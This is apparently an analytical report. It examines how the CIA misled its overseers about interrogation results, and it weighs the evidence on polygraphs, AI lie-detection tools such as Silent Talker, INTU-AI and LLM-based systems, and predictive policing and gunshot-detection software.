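The full committee first heard about the techniques a few hours before Bush told the public about the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had already entered CIA custody. The committee's leaders had known earlier, but their attempts to find out more achieved little. When the chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information in 2002, the CIA did not respond, and its officers noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January. The vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, wanted an investigation in 2005. The CIA resisted, and the next year it refused to give the full committee documents that he had requested.

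The White House was also to blame for this secrecy. It decided who could know about the programme, and kept it from the secretaries of state and defence until September 2003. According to a CIA email, the White House feared that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, would "blow his stack" if he found out what had been going on. The CIA has said that it was comfortable with the restrictions.

Helgerson had far better access than Congress. The CIA says his office reported full and direct access to its information and carried out nearly 60 investigations related to the programme. But CIA officers gave him false examples of success, which he included in his 2004 review, and the CIA never corrected them. In July 2005 Goss asked him to finish his existing reviews before starting new ones. Two years later Hayden ordered a review of the inspector general's practices. The Senate committee regarded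 both as interference. The CIA replied that Helgerson rejected Goss's request within days and carried on as before, and that Hayden was responding partly to complaints of bias. Helgerson seems to have kept his independence, but he never got the study he had asked for.

### Did the CIA mislead its overseers?

The CIA accepts that some of what it told its overseers was wrong, but denies that it meant to deceive them. By its own count, it had described 11 of the committee's 20 examples accurately every time. It had made isolated mistakes about four, and been imprecise or wrong about another four without changing the main point. It had repeatedly misdescribed only one. It used to say that interrogations had helped stop an attack on the American consulate in Karachi, when they had revealed a plot and led the consulate to take extra precautions. The CIA also argued that deliberate deception on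 the scale the committee described would have required a years-long conspiracy involving three directors and many analysts.

The published record does not prove such a conspiracy, and the briefing of July 2003 shows how overseers can get a false picture without one. One officer asks for good examples, others supply them, and their superiors pass them on, though each of them may sincerely believe in the programme.

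It is harder to defend the CIA as sincere where its officers noticed a mistake and the agency kept repeating it. Some CIA officers objected to the claim that the programme had thwarted José Padilla's dirty bomb plot. The CIA has said it regrets taking until 2007 to start describing Padilla without mentioning the bomb. It blames inattention, which is possible, but it had used the story to defend the programme for years.

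### The circle

The claims about effectiveness mattered because the programme's legality came to depend on them. In 2002 there were no results yet, so the Justice Department relied on the CIA's description of Abu Zubaydah. The CIA said its interrogators were "certain" that he was withholding information about planned attacks, but the interrogators had written that they aimed to become confident that he was not. The CIA also called him the third or fourth man in al-Qaeda, although its source had retracted this and a CIA lawyer had received an email saying so three weeks earlier. The agency later concluded that he had never been a member of al-Qaeda.

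By 2005 the Justice Department needed evidence that the techniques worked. The Constitution forbids officials to treat people in a way that "shocks the conscience", and whether harsh treatment does so depends partly on the government's reason for it. In March, Steven Bradbury, the department lawyer in charge of the question, said that case studies showing the value of the intelligence would be helpful. The CIA sent him its success stories. On 30 May he issued an opinion that the techniques were lawful, citing "substantial quantities of otherwise unavailable actionable intelligence". The two outside reviewers did not report until September.

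Bradbury did not check the stories. Three years later, a Senate committee asked him whether the CIA could have got the information by gentler means. He answered that he had to "rely on the professional judgment of the folks involved at the agency" on effectiveness.

The approvals became part of the case for the programme. In July 2003 the CIA assured the White House that the attorney general had approved the techniques and that the leaders of the congressional committees knew all about them. In September 2006 Bush said in a speech, using material supplied by the CIA, that the programme had produced information the government could not get anywhere else. In July 2007 the Justice Department quoted the speech in a new opinion as evidence that the techniques were necessary. To a reader of that opinion, the president and the CIA would have appeared to agree independently, but both claims came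 from the CIA.

Agreement of this kind is very weak evidence that the techniques work. To use invented numbers, suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that they work, and that reviewers who get their facts from the programme's staff would call it a success 95% of the time if it worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. One favourable review should then raise her estimate only to 54%, because 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.4) is about 0.54. Three independent favourable reviews would raise it to 63%. If all three reviewers talked to the same staff, the second and third reviews would add almost nothing.

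The Justice Department's lawyers did act quickly on one occasion, when someone outside the programme gave them independent facts about how the CIA was using the techniques. Helgerson's 2004 review showed that interrogators had waterboarded prisoners differently from how the CIA had described it to the department. Jack Goldsmith, who then headed the office that wrote the legal opinions, told the CIA that its practice might not match the assumptions behind the department's approval. He added that his office had never formally decided whether the techniques were constitutional. Tenet suspended the techniques that month.

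Nobody gave them similar facts about effectiveness, and the CIA had little incentive to look for any. The Justice Department had warned that its conclusions might not hold if the facts changed, so a rigorous study that found the techniques useless could have led it to withdraw its legal approval. Bradbury renewed that approval even though no study had been done.

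## Can machines detect lies or hostile intent?

Machines can tell staged lies from truthful answers better than chance, and some do it better than people, who are right about 54% of the time. There is much less evidence that machines can do this with real suspects, travellers or employees. American police began using the polygraph, one such machine, in the 1920s, and US security agencies still rely on it.

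### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweating. The examiner first asks questions to learn how the person normally reacts, then asks about a crime or a breach of security and looks for sudden changes. Examiners carry out more than 2.5 million screenings a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020).

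None of these reactions is specific to lying. Someone who is afraid of not being believed may sweat as much as a liar. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people can react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group, or if others already think they are guilty. Counter-terrorism officers question many people in these situations.

The council's 2003 review drew on 57 studies of accuracy, all of which concerned a specific event, usually a mock crime. The council concluded that in such cases the polygraph can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested have not learned how to beat it. In screening, the examiner doesn't know what an employee may have done, so he must ask broad questions, such as whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two employees who made the same small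 slip may understand that question differently. The council thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate for screening, which requires far more accuracy than the polygraph has even in mock crimes because spies are so rare.

Studies of real cases often rely on confessions to establish who was lying, but the test itself helps to produce those confessions. Suppose police replace the polygraph with a coin toss and try it on 100 suspects, half of them guilty. The coin "fails" 25 guilty people and 25 innocent ones, and the police pressure only those 50 to confess. If they confess at the same rates as people in Russano's cheating experiment when the experimenters used both tactics (87% of the guilty and 43% of the innocent), about 22 guilty people and 11 innocent ones will confess. Every confession seems to confirm the coin, because everyone who confessed had failed. The police release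 the 25 guilty people who passed, and few of them will ever reveal the mistake.

In 2006, police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus of robbery. He asked for a polygraph test to clear his name, took it days after his mother died, and failed. The officer who tested him told the jury that he had never seen anyone show signs of deception and later turn out to be truthful. He may well have believed this. Mervilus spent more than three years in prison before an appeals court threw out the conviction, and a second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes.

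Federal agencies that screened their staff with polygraphs were no better able to notice errors. The National Research Council found that the agencies did not collect data in a form that could be used to measure the test's accuracy. The agencies had not settled whether the test was meant to catch serious security violators or to prompt admissions, however minor.

### What the admissions are worth

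The best argument for keeping polygraph examinations is that people admit things during them. But the council found no evidence that people admit more when examined with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one.

Polygraph examiners are often interrogators too. A US government advertisement for a polygraph examiner on USAJOBS calls for experience conducting "in-depth interrogations in an attempt to elicit admissions or confessions" when the results indicate deception. An examiner who trusts the machine then has a seemingly scientific reason to presume guilt, which makes false confessions more likely.

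US Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) experience with polygraphs is harder to interpret. A 2010 law requires the agency to polygraph applicants for law enforcement jobs, according to an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2017). Nearly one in five applicants admitted to disqualifying crimes or drug use in the interview before the test (The Washington Times, 2017). CBP tested about 2,300 of them anyway, spending $5.1 million over four years. Some had already confessed to drug smuggling or human trafficking (Government Executive, *CBP Administered Polygraphs to Applicants Already Admitting Drug Smuggling, Human Trafficking*, 2017).

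The applicants made these admissions before the examiner took any readings, but they may have talked because they knew the test was coming. The $5.1 million is easier to judge, because the test results could not have affected whether CBP hired them.

CBP still uses the polygraph. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported that CBP relaxed some of its rules, including those on past marijuana use, and that pass rates generally improved. By GAO's account, CBP changed what counted against an applicant. That is a sensible way to hire more people, but it doesn't make the polygraph better at detecting lies.

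The Justice Department's inspector general found that the Drug Enforcement Administration had given some special agents and analysts access to classified information after their polygraph tests indicated deception. The inspector general treated this as a security risk, and it may have been one. But if the polygraph is as weak at screening as the National Research Council thought, many of those people had probably told the truth.

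The Pentagon still uses polygraphs despite criticism of them. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported in September 2026 that investigators were looking for people who had leaked information to journalists. Some of the country's highest-ranking military officials took the test, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Drawing on a 27-year career with the CIA, O'Neill (2026) called such tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*.

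The polygraph is better suited to a leak inquiry than to mass screening, because a leak inquiry concerns a particular event and a small group. But if one of 50 people was the leaker and the test was right 90% of the time, it would still flag about five innocent people along with the leaker.

### Watching passengers at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, tried to detect hostile intent without machines. From 2007 to 2012 it spent about $900 million on its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques programme, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). By 2012 some 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports. They watched people in the queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for any of 94 signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers searched passengers who had enough points and had a casual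 conversation with them lasting about 13 minutes, then referred those who still seemed suspicious to a police officer.

Before expanding the programme, the TSA had tested only whether airports could run it, not whether it found dangerous people. The 54% figure for human observers comes from reviews GAO examined, which covered more than 400 studies of lie detection. Police training made no difference to accuracy. Most of the signs that people associate with lying, such as fidgeting and avoiding eye contact, were only weakly linked to it, and one review found that liars move their hands and feet less.

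The Department of Homeland Security's own study, published in 2011, was more favourable. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour with 71,589 picked at random. The behavioural method found substantially more "high-risk" passengers, meaning people with forged documents or prohibited items, or whom the police arrested. GAO objected that the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, and may have searched or questioned them less carefully. Airports also joined the study at different times of year, when they had different kinds of passengers.

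Even a perfect comparison would not have shown whether terrorists could be detected, because someone with a forged passport usually isn't planning to attack an aeroplane. A 2008 study for the Defense Department, which GAO cited, criticized researchers for treating the discovery of drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as success in finding terrorists.

The most revealing experiment took place in another country in 2010. Passengers whom officers chose for their behaviour were questioned further more often than passengers chosen at random. But the two groups looked different, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a control group who physically resembled the chosen passengers, and the gap in questioning disappeared. They concluded that the first result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour. Their sample was small, but the American study had no such control.

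GAO said that nobody had shown that the method worked, but it did not claim to have shown that it was useless. It recommended that the TSA limit spending on the method until there was evidence that it worked. The department disagreed. In 2015 Congress ordered that $25 million of the TSA's headquarters budget be withheld until the agency reported on its evidence. The TSA cut its list of signs to 36 and collected 178 sources to support them. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), 137 of the sources were things like news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 contained valid evidence for any of the signs, and they supported eight of the 36.

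A TSA spokesman told BuzzFeed that the agency "remains steadfast in the effectiveness of behavior detection". In the same fiscal year, however, the TSA ended the separate programme and moved about 2,660 officers and $196 million into ordinary screening. GAO was told that its recommendation was one of several reasons for the reduction in officers. Pressure from auditors and Congress had therefore helped to shrink an unproven programme ten years after it began, but the practice continued. HSToday reported that in 2019 screeners were still looking for suspicious behaviour while doing other jobs, such as checking documents.

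### From a face to a score

GAO was more hopeful about software, which can examine video frame by frame and combine signs that a person would miss, but it noted that the research was at an early stage.

Most AI lie detectors work in roughly the same way. Researchers record some people lying and others telling the truth. Software turns each recording into numbers that represent features such as blink rate, head angle, vocal pitch, pupil width or word choice. A program called a classifier then adjusts the weight it gives to each number, and to combinations of them, until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. For a recording of someone new, it produces a score, such as a 70% probability of deception. The operator or the manufacturer chooses the score above which the system flags a person as suspicious.

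Silent Talker, developed at Manchester Metropolitan University, tracks about 40 features of a person's face and posture. Jim O'Shea, one of its developers, told MIT Technology Review that the team had no working model of how lying produces these movements and did not need one, because "We let the AI figure it out." But a classifier will use anything that distinguishes liars from truth-tellers in its training data. If the liars were more nervous, it may learn to detect nervousness.

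Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, separates the technological question of whether software can recognise a facial movement from the psychological question of whether that movement means a person is lying. Software may well be better than people at recognising the movement, but psychologists do not agree on which expressions accompany lies, or even on whether any reliably do.

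The developers' figures sound fairly impressive.

| Tool | What it measures | Accuracy its developers reported | Evidence as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Talker | Face and posture | Up to about 80% | Small published studies, including one that trained the system on 32 people |
| AVATAR, an airport-style kiosk | Face, body and voice | About 85% | No independent replication |
| EyeDetect | Pupil size and other eye responses | About 85% | Studies of up to 150 people, mostly from one laboratory |

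Charles Honts, a psychologist on the advisory board of the company that sells EyeDetect, said he found the system interesting but did not use it. He wanted other researchers to replicate the results first.

Neuro-ID, a company whose software looks for signs of fraud in how people type and move a mouse, could compare its scores with what happened later. In a case study of 20,000 online applications, fewer than half of the people with the worst scores turned out to be fraudsters, and only about 10% of those with somewhat better scores posed a fraud risk. Scores like these may help a shop decide whose details to check, but an officer who used them to decide whom to detain would mostly detain innocent people.

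### Why laboratory accuracy is too high

More than 70% of studies of machine lie detection used simulated situations, and 75% of the datasets were in English, according to a review cited in *INTU-AI* (Garcia, Grilo and colleagues, 2025). A volunteer who pretends to have stolen $50 risks almost nothing, while real suspects have a lot to fear even if they are innocent. The National Research Council found no convincing evidence for polygraph examiners' argument that this greater fear should make real liars easier to catch.

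Small samples make accuracy estimates imprecise. If a tool classifies 26 of 32 people correctly, its accuracy in that test is 81%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 65% and 91%. The test must also use people the tool has never seen. If other recordings of the same person were in its training data, the tool may recognise the person instead of any sign of lying.

A lie-detection tool can perform worse in new conditions, in ways that are hard to predict. Janet Rothwell, who built the first version of Silent Talker, recalled that it failed completely when someone wore glasses. The 32 people in the 2018 training data included twice as many men as women, and no black or Hispanic people. At a border post, the tool would have to handle glasses, poor lighting, interpreters and travellers from all over the world.

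An agency could correct for some of this if it learned the truth about the people it tested, but it usually doesn't. Travellers whom a tool wrongly clears will go on their way, and officers may never find out whether a nervous man they turned away had lied. If they question the flagged people until some confess, the confessions will make the tool seem accurate, just as they would if a coin toss had decided whom to question.

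Giving a person the final decision does not necessarily improve accuracy. In a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, which Garcia and colleagues describe, a machine alone distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 69% accuracy. When people could overrule it, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. One explanation is that people tend to believe what others tell them. Police officers may instead tend to disbelieve people, but nothing suggests that this would make them better at correcting the machine.

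### iBorderCtrl

Silent Talker's best-known use was in iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up crossings at the European Union's land borders. The EU offered €4.5 million for the project. Before a journey, a traveller would answer questions from an animated border guard on a computer while software analysed webcam video of the traveller's face. Border guards would later see a risk score. The project tested the system on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia.

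Silent Talker's developers filmed 80 women in Tanzania taking online courses on HIV treatment and condom use, and used the software to guess who had understood. It predicted with 80% accuracy who would pass a short exam. This result led one of the organisers of iBorderCtrl, a border project, to invite the developers to join, although the study had tested understanding rather than lying. The 80% is also hard to interpret without the pass rate. If 80% of the women passed, a program that always guessed "pass" would have been just as accurate.

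The evidence on detecting lies was also thin. The 32-person training set comes from a paper the developers published in 2018, the year the border pilot began. By 2020, the group had published no results substantially more accurate than the 80% that Rothwell's version reached at its best. A tool that wrongly flagged even 20% of honest travellers would undermine the aim of speeding up border crossings.

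In October 2018 the European Commission called the project a "success story" and promised it would help prevent crime and terrorism. After activists and politicians objected, a spokesperson described it as a purely theoretical research project, and an organiser said the lie detector might not be part of the final design. Silent Talker kept advertising its role in the project.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for the project's documents. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had been wrong to refuse all access to some of them, but allowed it to protect the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. The case was about access to documents, so neither court decided whether the lie detector worked.

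### INTU-AI

Garcia and colleagues built INTU-AI for the Polícia Judiciária Militar, the Portuguese military's criminal investigation police. The program transcribes and summarises recorded interrogations and fills in the official forms. It also labels every ten seconds of a recording with the main emotion it finds in the person's face, voice and words. If these don't match, the interrogator is supposed to consider whether the person is hiding something.

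The paper describes INTU-AI as a decision-support tool that leaves the judgement to people. The tool's developers tested the part that handles paperwork much more thoroughly than the part meant to detect concealment.

| Part of INTU-AI | What the developers tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 34 interrogations invented by ChatGPT | Word error rate of 15.9% |
| Transcription | Scenes from 10 episodes of a Portuguese courtroom drama | Word error rate of 13.2% |
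| Emotion in text | Labelled sentences translated into Portuguese | F1 score of 0.67 |
| Emotion in face and voice | No accuracy test | None |
| Detecting lies or concealment | No test | None |
| The program as a whole | Questionnaire for 23 members of the force | Mostly favourable |

(An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. A similar model working in English scored 0.86.)

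Privacy rules kept the developers from using real interrogations, so trainee inspectors played both interrogator and suspect. About 65% of questionnaire respondents agreed that the emotion tools were accurate, and the rest neither agreed nor disagreed. Some doubted that the models suited criminal investigations. The respondents' opinions are useful evidence of whether the program is pleasant to use, but not of whether it is accurate, because they had no way of knowing what a suspect really felt. All of them agreed that it made writing reports more efficient, a believable benefit that they could judge.

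Comparing three emotion detectors may also create false inconsistencies. Suppose a suspect is plainly afraid, and her face, voice and words all show it. If each detector is right two-thirds of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will detect fear in only about 30% of the segments (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). In the other 70%, at least one will be wrong, and the interrogator will almost always see a mismatch. The real figure could be better or worse, because nobody has measured the face and voice detectors on Portuguese suspects, and the voice detector was trained on English speech.

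INTU-AI also cannot tell speakers apart in its transcripts. If it analyses the words of the whole conversation, an angry question from the interrogator could make the suspect seem angry. The developers plan to fix this. They also hope to train new models on real interrogations once they can get labelled data, but the labelling will require someone who knows what the suspects were feeling.

The head of the force's criminal department praised the transcription and said that reading emotions "may allow us to open new lines of investigation". An officer who likes the program because it saves him hours of typing may well come to trust its emotion graphs too.

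### Can language models spot lies?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can analyse what a person says instead of how they look. This is a better starting point because the evidence for verbal signs of lying is stronger than for facial ones. Tim Brennen and Svein Magnussen, whose reviews Garcia and colleagues summarise, put the accuracy of verbal methods at about 70%. Some machine learning studies report more than 90%, but they rely heavily on simulated data.

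In 2024 researchers presented AIDI, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to question people and judge whether they were telling the truth. It was right 77.33% of the time, compared with 56% for people and 33% for ChatGPT-4 on its own. The 33% figure is odd because, if the task was a choice between truth and lie, reversing ChatGPT-4's answers would have made them right 67% of the time.

Garcia and colleagues give AIDI's accuracy but not the number of people tested, how often it accused truthful people, or how often it missed lies. A police force would need both error rates before buying it, because systems with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If half of the statements were lies, a system could score 77% by catching every lie and accusing 46% of the truthful people, or by believing every truthful person and missing 46% of the lies.

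GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models, which are much better at most text tasks, may also be better at detecting lies. But researchers still need examples of real lies to train or test them, and some datasets mix lies with mistakes. One system with a reported accuracy of 85% was trained partly on data from PolitiFact, a website that checks politicians' claims, but a politician who says something false may believe it.

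The most promising use of language models may be to search for contradictions rather than to judge honesty. According to Brennen and Magnussen, the most reliable way to catch a liar is to compare what he says with independent evidence, and to reveal that evidence gradually so that he has a chance to contradict it. This takes a lot of work, but a model that could search thousands of pages of phone records and earlier statements for contradictions would save much of it. An officer could also check each contradiction against the documents, which he could not do if the model only reported a raised probability of deception.

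### Who uses these tools?

The public record of official use is incomplete, and much of it comes from companies that sell the tools. By 2018, police departments in Salt Lake City and in Columbus, Georgia, had used EyeDetect to screen job applicants. In 2020, the Israeli company Nemesysco told MIT Technology Review that police in New York and sheriffs in the American Midwest used its voice analysis to interview suspects. Any of these agencies may have stopped since. The Portuguese military police have had access to INTU-AI since January 2025, and the paper describes it as at an early stage after deployment, with further testing under way.

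Agencies have also abandoned such projects. The US Department of Homeland Security tried to build a system to detect criminal tendencies from people's eye and body movements. An early version had people stand on a balance board from a video game. The department wound down the project in 2011. Researchers who knew the project said officials could not agree whether to rely on micro-expressions, the tiny involuntary facial movements that some psychologists believe reveal hidden feelings.

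In response to a 2025 question to police forces, North Yorkshire Police and Northamptonshire Police both said they had not used any AI for lie detection in the previous five years. They are only two of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, and the question did not cover the intelligence services. Because the question was limited to "lie detection", a force that used a program like INTU-AI to read suspects' emotions could perhaps also have answered no.

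## Do predictive and surveillance tools find the people they are meant to find?

Researchers and auditors have tested the tools that police use to predict crimes and search for suspects much better than anyone has tested lie detectors in the field, because a crime forecast is easier to check. Somebody either reports a burglary in the predicted place that night or doesn't, whereas a lie detector examiner rarely learns whether the person lied. The test results vary a lot from tool to tool.

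### Predicting where crimes will happen

PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the US, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that reviewed the evidence in July 2026. Its model came from research on earthquakes. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in each square at time t:

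λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds extra risk that fades at the rate ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. With invented values of 0.2 for θ and 0.1 per day for ω, a burglary would add about 0.018 expected crimes per day after one day and 0.001 per day after a month. The software ranks the squares and gives officers a map of the top 20 for each shift.

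*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the software with police analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The analysts also chose 20 squares for each shift, using any method they liked. To keep patrols from affecting the score, the researchers counted only crimes in squares that officers had not been told to visit.

| Place | Crimes in the software's squares | Crimes in the analysts' squares | Crimes in random squares |
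|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software outperformed the analysts in all three places and saved them 1.5 to 4 hours a day, but it missed at least 90% of the crimes in each place. In Los Angeles, it picked about 100 squares for every crime it correctly predicted.

Better predictions are useful only if patrols can act on them. Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols following the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols following the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4% is a comparison with no patrols in the chosen squares, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, presents it as an improvement over the analysts. The estimated effect of a minute's patrol was about twice as large with the software's maps,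 but the difference is well within the margin of error, so the trial did not establish that the software improved on the analysts.

The 7.4% also has a weaker basis than the word "randomized" suggests. The researchers randomly chose which map officers got each day, but not how long officers spent in the squares. Officers went there when they had time, and they have more time on quiet days, so some of the link between more patrolling and less crime may exist because low crime left more time to patrol. Comparing crime on days with each type of map avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on 62 days with the software's maps and 347 on 62 days with the analysts' maps. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software's maps and 8.9 with the analysts'. These numbers don't show a benefit, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small one.

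Two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisers, as the paper disclosed. Independent trials have been less favourable. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND found no significant fall in property crime from a model the police had built themselves. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2020), Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to three kinds of patrol or to a control group. Property crime fell by 31% where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but unmarked cars made no difference. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, calls the 31% fall significant, but *Was the pope to blame?*, a later analysis, says the experiment "worked practically, but not statistically". Because so few crimes happen in such small areas, a large percentage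 fall can be due to chance.

The 2024 review covered only models that combine several sources of data, so it excluded PredPol. Of its 161 studies, 155 only ran models on old data or looked for variables that might predict crime. The other six tested predictions in the field, and three of those checked whether crime had moved to nearby areas. Five of the six reported some benefit, though studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

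### Plainfield

In Plainfield, New Jersey, the police bought software from PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) and then hardly used it. This wasted money but made for a good test, because patrols could not have prevented the predicted crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with reported crimes. It counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place during the predicted shift, which lasted over 11 hours.

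Fewer than 100 of the predictions were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and serious assault and 0.1% for burglary. These rates are low, but serious crimes are so rare in any one block on any one night that even a good forecast will usually be wrong. In the Los Angeles trial that the software won, only about 1% of the squares it picked contained a crime.

Comparing the software with chance is a fairer test. The Markup thought it did only slightly better than picking spots on a map at random. That seems about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the robbery and assault squares active at any moment took up roughly 2% of the city, even with the slightly enlarged squares that The Markup used. Of the 139 robberies and assaults, 20 (14%) fell inside those squares. The burglary squares took up about 3.5% of the city,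 and 7% of the burglaries fell inside them.

Officers already know which streets have the most robberies, so they don't choose where to patrol at random. The Markup did not compare the software with a map of last year's crimes. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. A correct prediction also counts as a miss if nobody reported the crime. If victims reported only 41% of the robberies and assaults, as one national survey found for violent crime, the true success rate might be about 1.4%.

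The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) asked 37 other police departments whether any arrest had resulted directly from one of the company's predictions, and none could name one. The company could reply that its aim was to deter crime, not to catch people. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the squares, and that a restaurant robbery had taken place ten feet from a predicted location. David Guarino, a captain in the same department, didn't know of the robbery. He said of the software, which had cost $20,500 in the first year, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all."

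Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes.

### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013 the Chicago police began using a list of people whom an algorithm had rated as likely to be murdered. The first version of the algorithm counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim. The reasoning was sound, since earlier research had found that murders cluster within social networks. A central police unit reviewed the results, put 426 people on the list and sent it to district commanders, who were supposed to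 act on it.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for RAND. Chicago had 405 homicides over the following year, and three of the victims were on the list.

| Group | Share murdered within a year |
|---|---|
| People on the list | 0.7% |
| Others with an arrest link to a homicide victim | 0.4% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 0.029% |
| Residents with no criminal record | 0.003% |

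A person on the list was 233 times as likely to be murdered as a resident with no record. A salesman could truthfully quote that figure, even though more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year and more than 99% of the victims were not on it. Most of the list's improvement over selecting from the general public came from knowing who had an arrest link to a victim, which the police could have looked up without a risk score.

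Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and found no significant difference in how many were shot or killed. The police had no real plan for helping the people on the list. Commanders got little guidance, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers watched. Officers mostly made contact with the people on it more often.

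People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on only nine arrests, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The Chicago police suggested that officers had looked through the list for suspects after shootings. If so, they were using a list of possible victims to find suspects. Some of the nine may well have been guilty, in which case the list helped to solve crimes. But extra arrests of people because they were on the list would make even a useless list look accurate.

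The same problem affects the developers' later claim that 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The comparable figure for the first version was 6.8% in a year, counting people who were shot and people arrested for shootings. The later model used more information, such as whether someone had previously been shot, and may have been much better. But a test that counts arrests needs to separate the model's accuracy from the effects of police acting on its predictions.

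By 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores on Chicago's Strategic Subject List high enough to attract police attention, according to the R Street Institute. The city's inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable, and the police department quietly ended the programme in November 2019, the Chicago Sun-Times reported in *CPD decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’* (2020).

Being flagged was much worse in Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, including children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said the instruction was to press people until they moved away or sued. Four people sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run such a programme again.

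The idea behind both lists has some merit. A few people commit or suffer a large share of serious violence, and the R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most programmes that warned such people and offered them help reduced violence. The institute also thinks well of risk terrain modelling, which looks for features of places, such as vacant lots, that make crime more likely. In Newark, New Jersey, a housing organisation used this method to decide which vacant lots to build on. Both approaches give officials options besides sending in more police.

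Police departments now rarely buy crime prediction as a separate product. Companies include it in larger systems that also handle cameras, records and live maps, which makes it harder for outsiders to test. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a report that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and telling local police which drivers to stop, though the drivers were not suspected of any specific crime. In the same month, Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* that five police forces in the English East Midlands were ending a pilot with the data company Palantir.

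### Listening for gunshots

ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking sells, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and software works out the location from the differences. The company's staff listen to the recording, and if they think it was a gunshot, the system alerts the police.

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime in about 4,500 of them, or 9%, according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*. Excluding alerts for which police recorded no outcome raises the share to about 11%, based on the count in WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* reported that only 1,056 alerts appeared to lead directly to police stopping someone.

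The company replied that auditors had put its accuracy at 97%, based on feedback from more than 120 customers (Fox News' *Chicago inspector general criticizes 33 million ShotSpotter system amid rise shootings*). The 9% and the 97% can both be correct because they measure different things, but neither is a good measure of accuracy. An officer who finds no casings and no victim can't conclude that nobody fired a gun, because the gunman may have driven off or used a revolver, which keeps its casings. The 9% therefore understates how often the system detected a real shot. But the officer also can't prove a false alarm to report to the company, so customer feedback will overstate that rate.

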